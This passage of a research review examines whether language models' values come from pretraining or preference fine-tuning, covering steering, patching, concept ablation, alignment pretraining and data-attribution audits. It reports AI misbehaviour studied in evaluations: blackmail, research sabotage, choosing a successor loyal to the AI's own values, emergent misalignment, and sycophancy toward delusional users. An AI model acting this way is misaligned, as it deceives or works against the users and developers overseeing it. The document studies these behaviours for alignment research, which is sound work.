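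A second direction from the same conversations behaved more like a preference. Jiang and colleagues built this "boundary" axis by comparing paragraphs written after the player's first +1 for the correct rule with the paragraph that earned it. DPO raised the preferred word on this axis in both the user's message and the model's reply. Steering a word up the axis in the user's message made Qwen choose it more often, raising the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to win approval. This makes it the better of the two directions for finding values, though the evidence so far covers only arbitrary words.

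Jiang and colleagues say they did not study whether either axis comes from pretraining, and the question remains open. One result is tentative evidence that later training at least changed how Qwen uses the first axis. They measured activations along that axis just before the reply to each of about 57,000 real user prompts. In the tuned model, 33% of the prompts in the highest quarter asked it to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest quarter, and politically sensitive prompts tended to score low. The Qwen base model showed no such pattern, but they built the axis from the tuned model, so the base model may represent the same thing in a different direction.

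### Old neurons and new mixtures

The evidence favours reuse, at least for DPO. In four base models, training to reduce toxicity barely changed the neurons' output vectors but did change how strongly the neurons responded. In Qwen, DPO moved words along a direction the model already had, although this direction may have come from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The case for rotation or replacement depends mainly on Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders, which are too unreliable to support it, and on the exceptions Jain and colleagues found at higher learning rates.

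However, a model can reuse all its neurons and still rotate a feature. Suppose two neurons together represent an appeal to freedom, and their output vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Before DPO, the neurons' activations on a text with such an appeal are 3 and 1, so together they add $(3, 1)$ to the residual stream. After DPO, the activations are 1 and 3, so they add $(1, 3)$. Neither output vector has changed, but the cosine similarity between the two sums is 0.6, so the combined direction has turned by 53 degrees. A researcher could therefore correctly report both perfect reuse of the neurons and a large rotation of the feature.

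If preference training builds a new direction from existing neurons, pretraining supplied the neurons but perhaps not the priority the tuned model gives the value. The case that the value was inherited from pretraining is stronger if the direction itself also survived and still affects the tuned model's choices. Yang and colleagues measured changes along a toxicity direction fixed in advance, so their results do not show whether preference training changed the direction itself.

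What preference training changes also depends on the model and the method. Reduced activity in the toxic neurons explains ten times as much of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium as in Gemma 2 2B. DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. The size of the update probably matters too, but it can't be the only reason the methods differ, because DPO, SimPO and KTO had three different effects on Llama even with the same learning rate.

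A fairer comparison would start all six methods from the same base model, use the same training answers, and stop each method once it had changed the model's behaviour by the same amount. Researchers could then apply a probe trained on the base model to all six trained models without retraining it. If the probe still worked and removing its direction still changed a model's choices, the method would have kept the old representation in use. If only a new probe worked, training would have moved the representation or built another.

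## How can an inherited value be told from one taught in fine-tuning?

Four tests can help tell an inherited value from a taught one. The easiest is to run a base model's probe on its tuned version. The tests differ in how much they reveal about whether the tuned model's choices depend on a representation (use) and whether that representation came from pretraining (origin). The table lists them from the weakest evidence of inheritance to the strongest.

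| Test | Use | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a direction from the base model to the tuned model | Some evidence, mainly if removing the direction changes the model's choices | The direction is older than fine-tuning, but the priority may not be |
| Copy activations from one model into the other | Good evidence for the place patched | The same limit applies |
| Block a direction while fine-tuning is under way | Good evidence that training relied on it | Some evidence, if the direction comes from the base model |
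| Change the pretraining text and repeat the same fine-tuning | None about any particular representation | The best evidence available |

### Applying the base model's direction

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two models fine-tuned from it: Meta's Instruct version and one that other researchers had trained using only SFT. The models judged whether simple statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", were true. For each model, the researchers calculated a "truthfulness direction", the difference between its average activations for true and false statements.

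The directions were very similar, and the base model's direction worked in the tuned models. Used as a probe on statements about cities, it classified the Instruct model's activations correctly 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own direction. Over six sets of statements, the two directions' accuracies never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the activations also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as well as adding the Instruct model's own.

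Refusal gave a different result. Each tuned model refused all 100 harmless requests when the researchers added its own refusal direction. When they added the base model's direction instead, the SFT model refused 85% and the Instruct model only 8%. Removing the base model's direction hardly affected refusals in either model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

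The base model's direction may also have failed to transfer because it mostly represents the topic of the request. The researchers built these directions by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and the base model seldom refuses either kind. By contrast, the SFT model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of the harmless requests, although neither model descends from the other. Both rounds of fine-tuning may have drawn on something already in the base model that the comparison missed, or similar safety data may have taught both models similar directions. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against inheritance.

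Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can work even when fine-tuning has rotated the direction considerably. Suppose $b$ and $t$ are the base and tuned models' directions, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. Adding $\alpha b$ moves the activations by $\alpha c$ along $t$. If fine-tuning has rotated the direction by 60 degrees, $c$ is 0.5, and doubling the steering strength restores the full movement along $t$. But removing $b$ takes away only a share $c^2$ of the tuned model's component along $t$, which is 25% in this case and 81% when $c$ is 0.9, so removal is the stricter test. Such a rotation would also explain why the base model's refusal direction worked in the SFT model when added but not when removed.

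*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) infers from a steering experiment that fine-tuning had not rotated a model's honesty direction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the model before that fine-tuning raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the steering method. But the paper overlooks that the score ended far above its original level, so the steering may have been strong enough to work despite a large rotation.

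Transfer is better at showing which stage of training weakened the model's response to a direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied persona vectors from Olmo 3's pretraining to its SFT, DPO and final versions. SFT reduced the effect of the impoliteness vector, probably because its example answers are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only at DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little after that.

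None of this shows where a priority came from. A fine-tuned model may recognise falsehoods just as its base model did and still have learned from fine-tuning to prefer being candid to telling a pleasant falsehood.

### Patching between models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that looked beyond single directions. It examined an ability rather than a value, in models that are now several generations old. The models received sentences about the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and had to identify what a particular box contained. The base model, LLaMA 7B, was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with the task.

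The researchers looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that can do the task. They considered attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information between tokens, and found 72 that matter in the base model. Some of these heads locate the right box in the text and pass its position along, and others fetch the object found there. When the researchers replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, the base model still scored 66%.

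The same 72 heads produced most of the performance after fine-tuning. Using only these heads, the two arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%. A version tuned on conversations scored 65% with them, compared with 67% for the full model. Random sets of heads scored close to zero. But the arithmetic models' own circuits contained about 175 heads, so fine-tuning had also added other heads.

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran a tuned model and the base model on the same text and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to the tuned model's. Fine-tuning had improved an existing step, and the base model could use the improved output.

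Values need a different version of this experiment, in which the two runs use contrasting texts. If a base model and its tuned version both favour "Love" over "Freedom", copying activations between them on the same question will not change the answer, whether the tuned model kept the preference or relearned it in fine-tuning. Du and colleagues used contrasting texts for facts, copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. Copying from the base model into the tuned model almost always changed the answer as expected, while copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model could evidently still use the old representations, but it had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

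To test whether a value is inherited, researchers could record the base model's activations while it processes a description of someone who puts independence before family, then copy them into the tuned model as it generates advice for someone with the opposite priorities. If the advice shifts towards independence, the tuned model still uses the base model's representation. This would not show whether preference training had strengthened, weakened or reversed that representation's influence on the advice.

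### Intervening during fine-tuning

Researchers can remove a representation from pretraining during fine-tuning to test whether the training needs it to produce a trait, because tests on the finished model cannot show this. If the trait still develops, the data can teach it without that representation. If the trait does not develop but the model learns other things normally, the training relied on the representation.

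One way to do this is concept-ablation fine-tuning. At every step, the researchers remove from each activation vector whatever lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - VV^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. This is how Nadaf kept Qwen2.5 14B from becoming broadly misaligned, by removing the reckless-speaker directions throughout training. The timing made a large difference, because removing them only from the finished model eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. Someone who studied only the finished model would have greatly underestimated how much its training had depended on them.

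The result also depends on what the researchers block. When Nadaf left the activations alone and instead stopped certain weight matrices from changing along the same directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training could still produce the trait through other changes to the weights.

To test inheritance from pretraining, researchers would have to take the directions from the base model, which Nadaf did not do, and check that the model can still learn something comparable to the bad advice. They would also need to consider the length of training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduces emergent misalignment by blocking selected features during SFT, but describes a limit to the method under prolonged fine-tuning. If a blocked trait eventually returns, those features were the easiest way for the model to learn it, but perhaps not the only way.

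Preventative steering seems similar but is harder to interpret. Researchers add a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the "evil" direction and fitting the training data requires an activation of 3. Ordinary training has to raise the activation by 3. If the researchers add 2, training has to raise it by only 1. If they add 5, training has to lower it by 2, so when the steering stops, the model is less evil than when it started.

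Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found signs of this reversal in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Training on evil answers normally pushed the activations further along the evil direction, but with steering it pushed them the other way. Steering lowered the trained model's average evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering with a random direction of the same length made almost no difference. But when the researchers started from a model that was already evil, further training with steering left its score 61 points lower than further training without it.

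If a trait fails to appear under preventative steering, the training may have worked against it. The method also affects behavior it doesn't target. At the strength Grant and colleagues used, it roughly halved how well the model learned the harmless habit of writing in capital letters from the same data. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering for sycophancy and hallucination also changed how three models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait.

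Subtracting a direction during training can backfire for the same reason. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which the subtraction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, apparently because training compensated for it. Removing the component altogether is better for tracing a value, because the component is then zero whatever the weights do, and training has nothing to compensate for.

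### Changing the text that comes first

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text contained about AI. One version had ordinary web text, and another had most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and misbehaved in the other's.

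The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Some scenarios matched situations in the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

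| Pretraining text | Scenarios matching the documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same SFT and DPO, closely following Olmo 3's. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference must come from pretraining. The researchers could not measure that variation because they had the resources for only one run of each kind.

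The fine-tuning data may have made it easy for inherited values to survive. Its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users and seldom about an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. Under the formula for ideal preference training, starting preferences should persist where the data has so few examples. Preference data aimed at these scenarios might have closed the gap.

A difference between final models can show that pretraining mattered without showing that a value passed through unchanged. In one result, a model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI behaved worse than the ordinary version before fine-tuning but better after the same fine-tuning. Its final behaviour depended on its pretraining, but the preference it had shown as a base model did not persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that the text about misbehaviour may have made misbehaviour easier for later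 training to target.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that of the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different synthetic documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The pattern held across four training seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

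Identical fine-tuning can thus produce different values depending on what a model was trained on earlier. But these documents explained how the cheese preferences followed from the value, which web text hardly ever does. Li and colleagues also found that training on documents about an AI's principles, followed by fine-tuning, cut harmful behaviour in simulated office tasks from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. In the second model, fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well when it included written-out reasoning and enough examples. Harmful behaviour was then close to zero with both approaches, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

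### How far do the effects last?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) propose in *Teaching Claude Why* that where safety training gives little guidance, a model behaves as its pretraining text suggests an AI would in that situation. In a fictional scenario that tempted an AI to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories of admirable AIs, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat training. Its rate of blackmail in another scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate series of models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

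The comparison model for the stories skipped the document stage instead of training on other documents. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows why the comparison matters. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, one on their documents about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. The models still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though by less. On seven more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents scored similarly on five, and each did better on one of the other two. Both scored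 at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When tested as agents, the three models showed no overall difference.

Reminding the model of AI safety may therefore have mattered more than which side the documents took. An experiment on values needs at least two sets of documents that support opposite values, as the cheese experiment had. Otherwise, an improvement could come from the documents' subject instead of the value they favour.

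The studies had different results for how long the effects last, but they also differed in their documents, later training and tests. At most, they show that a value can pass from pretraining-style text into a tuned model, and that the value is less likely to appear in tests that are less similar to what the text described.

### Is midtraining part of the base model?

Only Tice and colleagues changed the whole of pretraining. The others took a model that had already finished most or all of pretraining and trained it on additional documents. Researchers call this stage midtraining, continued pretraining or synthetic document fine-tuning, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that all three terms fit its own procedure. In each case the model learns to predict the next token.

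If a base model is a model with no fine-tuning, the first two names imply that the documents are part of the base model's training and the third implies that they are not, although the training is the same. This training differs from ordinary pretraining in two ways that matter more than its name. The documents come last, when the model may retain them better, and they are far more concentrated than ordinary web text.

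Tice and colleagues tested how the timing of documents in training affects a model. Before fine-tuning, documents added late changed the model's choices more than documents spread throughout training. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model that saw documents throughout and 15.2% for the model that saw them only in a final billion tokens, even though the second model had seen about a tenth as many. In this case, adding documents late is a reasonable substitute for spreading them throughout, and it takes far fewer resources. These experiments show what pretraining-style text can do, but not that Llama's preference for freedom came from text scattered across the web.

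### A proposed experiment on freedom and love

The tests would be most informative if run together on the bias that Christian and colleagues found. The design below is a proposal that none of the studies above carried out.

Researchers would first give the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same supervised fine-tuning, then train reward models from both using the preference data and settings that Christian and colleagues published. If the existing gap between agency and communion disappeared, the bias in the original reward models would have depended on Google's and Meta's instruction tuning, which would rule out direct inheritance from pretraining.

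If the gap remained, the next step would be to create such a gap deliberately. Starting from the Olmo 3 7B base model, the researchers would train five groups of models on a further billion tokens, half of them new documents and half repeated from earlier training:

| Group | New documents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | People choose between independence and relationships, and independence wins | Plants one value |
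| Communion | The same situations, but relationships win | Plants the opposite value |
| Words only | Agency words such as "freedom" appear often, but nobody ranks them above anything | Measures the effect of word frequency |
| Neutral | Unrelated subjects | Provides a baseline |
| Taught | Unrelated subjects, followed later by SFT that favours agency | Shows what a taught value looks like |

The agency and communion documents should use both sets of words equally often and never call anything "the greatest thing". For the taught group, the researchers could follow Liu and colleagues, who used 5,000 examples to teach a single value to Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models. The other groups would get 5,000 neutral examples at the same point. All other training, including the general SFT and the preference training, would be identical. Each group should have about four models with different random seeds.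 Scaling proportionally from Tice and colleagues' computing time, the document stage would take about 36 hours per model on one H100, or 720 hours for all twenty.

The main measure would be how each reward model ranks agency and communion words. Let $A$ and $C$ be the median percentiles of the two sets, with 100 the highest score, as answers to questions about the best and the worst thing:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{best}} - C_{\text{best}}) - (A_{\text{worst}} - C_{\text{worst}})\big].$$

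A model that has a general bias toward agency words gives them the same advantage in both questions and scores zero. A model that ranks them 10 points higher for the best thing and 10 points lower for the worst thing scores 10. The researchers should also score full replies to dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion abroad or stay near an ageing parent.

They would then trace the planted value in four steps:

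1. Before any fine-tuning, find a direction in the agency models that separates speakers who put independence first from speakers who put relationships first, using identical text for both.
2. Remove that direction from the finished reward models and see whether $B$ falls.
3. Copy the component along that direction from a communion reward model into an agency one while both score the same answer. The shared ancestor makes this possible.
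4. Repeat the preference training with the direction removed throughout, and keep it removed when testing. As a control, remove a random direction that accounts for a similar share of the activations, which Nadaf did not do. The reward models should still judge unseen preference pairs as accurately as before.

Running the same steps on the taught group would show how well they distinguish an inherited value from a taught one. The taught group may well use the same direction, because its base model also represents the concept of independence. If so, steps 2 to 4 would identify the representation that carries the value, but only comparing the groups would show whether the value's priority came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

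The researchers should decide in advance what would count against inheritance. Suppose the agency and communion models differ by 20 points on $B$ before preference training. If they score the same afterward, with an uncertainty of no more than 2 points either way, and also give similar advice in the dilemmas, preference training has replaced the planted value. That would refute inheritance for this value and this amount of text, provided a separate test had shown that the models learned what was in the documents. If the gap lasted but removing the direction had no more effect than removing a random one, the value would be inherited through some other representation. If the words-only group moved as far as the agency group on single words but not in the dilemmas, the one-word test would be measuring word frequency, and the original finding about "Freedom" and "Love" would need to be re-examined.

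## Can value changes be predicted from the base model and the training data?

The tests above all require a fine-tuned model. If researchers understood how pretraining and fine-tuning together produce a value, they could also predict how a particular dataset would change a particular base model. Such predictions can also provide evidence about inheritance. A prediction based only on the text of the training examples is the same for every base model. If adding information about the base model's representations improves the prediction, then what the model learned in pretraining affects what it learns from the data.

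### Why a ranking of examples is not an explanation

Training data attribution works backwards from a behaviour someone has already noticed. The researchers who ranked Olmo 3's values, for example, noticed that after DPO the model had started to affirm the beliefs of users who seemed psychotic. They scored every preference pair for its influence on this change. The top-scoring pair prefers compliance to refusal, which seems to explain the change, although the lowest-scoring pair, from the same dataset, prefers a refusal.

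Ranking training pairs by their influence on a behaviour will always put some pair at the top, but it doesn't explain why the pairs pushing the other way were outweighed. Suppose 1,000 pairs each push a model towards compliance by 2 units and 1,500 pairs each push it back by 1. The model becomes more compliant even though most of the pairs oppose it, and the top-ranked pairs alone wouldn't reveal this. An accurate forecast has to capture both the combined effect of the whole dataset and how the model will generalise from it.

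### Training on one value and measuring the others

Liu and colleagues tested how training a model on one value affects its others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when the writer hopes for praise, and answering without moralising. They used four base models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, and trained separate copies on single values using either SFT or DPO. For SFT, another model wrote 5,000 examples per value. For DPO, they first gave each base model SFT on value-neutral data, then trained copies on 4,000 pairs per value from existing preference datasets. The datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 values, so the main comparisons are limited to training on those 49.

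Each copy then responded to scenarios in which two values conflict, 11,188 in all, and a language model scored how far the responses followed each value. Let $a$ be the starting model's average score for value $v_2$, between 0 and 1, and $a'$ the score after training on $v_1$. The generalization score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

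Suppose the starting model scores 0.4 on answering without moralising, and training on honest feedback raises this to 0.7. The model has gained 0.3 of a possible 0.6, so $G = 0.5$. If the score had instead fallen to 0.1, the model would have lost 0.3 of its original 0.4, and $G$ would be $-0.75$.

The average score for the value that a copy was trained on ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. Training also changed other values. In Qwen3 8B after DPO, the trained value had an average score of 0.33, and the others changed by an average of 0.18, up or down. A developer who trains a model on one value should therefore expect many others to shift by about half as much.

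Liu and colleagues tried to forecast these side effects by representing each value as a vector and checking whether values with similar vectors affected each other more. They made the simplest vectors by running a one-line description of each value through a text-embedding model, a separate network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They took other vectors from inside the base model, including persona vectors as well as gradients that estimate how training on answers that support the value would move the model's activations.

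Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with $G$, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. No method based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect moralising more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest, and accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The near-zero result for descriptions is more striking, because people who write a constitution reason mostly from descriptions.

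Some of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour rather than from using the model's activations. The same text-embedding model did much better with answers for and against each value than with descriptions, though the activations still did better. The activations came from models with no fine-tuning, and on average they predicted the effects of SFT better than activations from the versions with value-neutral SFT. The activations of a pretrained model therefore contain information about the effects of later fine-tuning.

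Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model would hold a set of values. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models were more likely to return to their values if they had been trained on sets whose values had more similar persona vectors (a rank correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values was not significantly related to this.

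### What a shared geometry of values implies

Persona vectors for the 66 values have much the same pattern of similarities in every model, with the average correlation of 0.84 mentioned earlier. The side effects of training are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the tables of $G$, but they differ more between training methods than between models. Tables from the same training method have a correlation of about 0.9, even across model families and sizes, while DPO and SFT tables have a correlation of only about 0.65, even for the same base model.

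The choice of method and data therefore affected the pattern of side effects more than the choice of base model did. All four base models received the same training examples for each method. If the answers that show honest feedback are also blunt, they will make any model blunter. The best forecast for a new base model may be what the same data did to another one. That forecast had a correlation of 0.9, twice the highest that any value vector achieved.

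Fine-tuning may well depend on this shared geometry. But the geometry would probably change little with different pretraining, as would the similar ordering of roles that Lu and colleagues found across models, so it is not evidence of an inherited value.

The geometry also doesn't show which values a model prioritizes. Two people can agree that candour is closer to courage than to tact and still disagree about whether candour or tact matters more. Similarly, Gemma and Llama could have the same geometry but rank love and freedom differently.

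Even with a correlation of 0.84, a few of the 2,145 pairs formed by the 66 values could be connected quite differently in two models. Those pairs are the best place to look for inherited differences, such as a closer link between warmth and family in one model than in another. Researchers would need to repeat the training with several random seeds to tell real differences from noise.

### Forecasting the effect of a mixed dataset

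Ordinary training data contain many values at once. The researchers who ranked Olmo 3's values tried to forecast how a whole dataset would change such a ranking. They gave each training example $i$ a vector $u_i$ and each value $v$ a vector $w_v$, then averaged how well the two matched over all $N$ examples:

$$\text{forecast}_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \cdot w_v.$$

They compared three ways of building the example vectors:

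| Method | For an SFT example | For a DPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer | Activations on the preferred answer minus those on the rejected one |
| Gradients | The direction in which training on the example would move the activations | The same, for the pair |
| Text embeddings | A comparison of the texts by a separate embedding model | The same, for the pair |

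Only the order of the forecasts is meaningful, because the value vectors share a large component, so a dataset may match nearly all of them. If the forecasts are 0.5 for candour, 0.4 for tact and 0.1 for luxury, the method predicts that candour will gain most and luxury least, but not that all three will rise.

Most forecasts correlated positively with the actual changes. Forecasts from activation differences were the most consistent, and they were better than those from text embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts to the whole dataset, so the values were spread through the data rather than concentrated in a few examples.

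Training Olmo on a dataset of ordinary programming requests answered with buggy code lowered some values related to safety. Text embeddings failed to predict this, presumably because the text is only about programming, but activation differences predicted it moderately well. The connection between careless code and less caution elsewhere apparently lies in how the model represents the code. This is the clearest sign in the study that a forecast needs the model as well as the data. It does not show that the connection came from pretraining. Testing that would require the same comparison across different base models.

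Refusal complicates these forecasts, as it did the rankings, because a method that predicted only whether refusals would increase could forecast much of the change. The activation forecasts sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain, but the researchers describe their overall results as somewhat inconclusive.

The method failed on HH-Harmless, the part of the HH-RLHF dataset about avoiding harm. The preferred answer in these pairs is the safer one, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer, but it became less safe. Even the preferred answers were far less safe than what Olmo would have written. If Olmo's own answer scored 9 for safety, the preferred answer 4 and the rejected answer 2, the preferred answer would be 2 points safer than the rejected one, but training on the pair would still pull Olmo towards an answer 5 points less safe than its own. The starting model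 can therefore affect the direction of a change as well as its size.

A further experiment suggests that a model's existing values are easier to strengthen than to reverse. The researchers trained the Olmo SFT model on 16,000 of its usual DPO pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped data made cautious values rise, and the changes were larger and easier to predict than with the original labels. Under the formula for ideal preference training, swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the reward differences, so the log-odds should have moved equally far in opposite directions. The difference may arise because SFT had already made Olmo more cautious, so the swapped data pushed it further in the same direction.

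The caution that resisted reversal came largely from SFT, so the experiment provides little evidence about values from pretraining. Refusals are also short and similar, which may make them easier to learn than the many ways of complying. Repeating the swap on a model that starts out incautious would show whether the starting value or the simplicity of refusal matters more.

Forecasts of the mechanism itself are less developed. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) estimates which neurons will matter for a task after SFT by training briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolating. The paper tests this on tasks that have right answers, such as arithmetic.

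### Auditing preference data with a model's features

Sparse autoencoder features make it possible to inspect a dataset without starting from a list of values. Bhalla and colleagues did this for Dolci, the collection of data used to fine-tune Olmo 3. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the SFT part of Dolci, trained an autoencoder on the resulting model's activations, and examined the preference pairs as follows:

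1. Record which features are active in each preferred and rejected answer, and group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, regardless of which answer people or models preferred.
3. Within each group of pairs, calculate $u$, which measures how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
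4. Subtract the average of $u$ over the rest of the dataset:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in group}}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside group}}[u].$$

The subtraction removes general tendencies, such as longer answers activating more features of every kind. Suppose only the preferred answer contains a refusal in 20% of pairs about dangerous requests, and only the rejected answer does in 50%. Then $u$ averages $-0.30$ for these pairs. If it averages $+0.05$ elsewhere, $\Delta$ is $-0.35$, and the audit predicts that training will discourage refusal of dangerous requests.

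Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions of changes tied to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

These figures are not comparable with the correlation of 0.45 for value vectors. Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes in features on prompts from Dolci, using the preference data the model would train on. Many common features concern formatting and tone. Liu and colleagues predicted choices in unfamiliar conflicts without using the training data. The audit is strong evidence that DPO teaches the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, but not that researchers can predict how a model will choose in a dilemma.

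The audit's main finding was that Dolci contains pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. On standard tests, models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, consistent with the fall in Olmo's cautious values. The audit also found behaviours that few people would think to test for, such as flattering users who propose speculative physics. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. DPO made Olmo more willing to write such stories.

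Once an audit has found a concept, researchers can change how much training rewards it. One method subtracts a multiple of the concept's score $s(x,y)$ from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

A negative $\lambda$ rewards the concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues used this approach to increase refusals of harmful requests in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion weights, without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests.

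Sycophancy was harder to change. The model was already sycophantic after SFT, and the preference data contained little about sycophancy outside physics, so even a large $\lambda$ only returned sycophancy to roughly its SFT level. Removing preference pairs with questionable fan fiction also didn't stop DPO from making the model more willing to write it. The team found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. When a behaviour persists after removing the preference data that seem to teach it, an earlier training stage is a plausible cause, although related examples that the filter missed could also be responsible.

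### From a concept back to its training examples

Influence functions are the classic method of attribution. They estimate how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if one training example $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z, \phi) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ shows how the model's loss on the example depends on its weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ shows how the behaviour depends on them. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and multiplying the example's gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives an estimate of how the weights would move.

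Usually $\phi$ measures how well the model predicts one particular answer, so the method tends to find examples that share words with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the strength of a chosen direction $v$ in the activations as $\phi$. If $v$ represents candour, a researcher can look for examples that strengthened candour in general, rather than examples that made one candid sentence more likely.

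They also show that a much simpler calculation approximates this. If one ignores $H$ and the way different inputs depend on the same weights, the influence is roughly proportional to

$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the activation on the training answer and $a(x,y')$ is the activation on the answer the model would have given. This is the same comparison that the forecasts for SFT used. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds and the simpler one 142. Leaving out the model's own answer cut the time to 57 seconds, at the risk of giving high scores to examples that would teach the model nothing new.

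Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5 7B without the highest-scoring examples from datasets that were half harmless and half bad, such as incorrect medical advice. Removing the examples that the full method ranked highest reduced the model's "evil" score the most, and the methods that needed less compute often matched ordinary influence functions. If $v$ came from a base model, the same approach could show which fine-tuning examples had strengthened or weakened an inherited direction.

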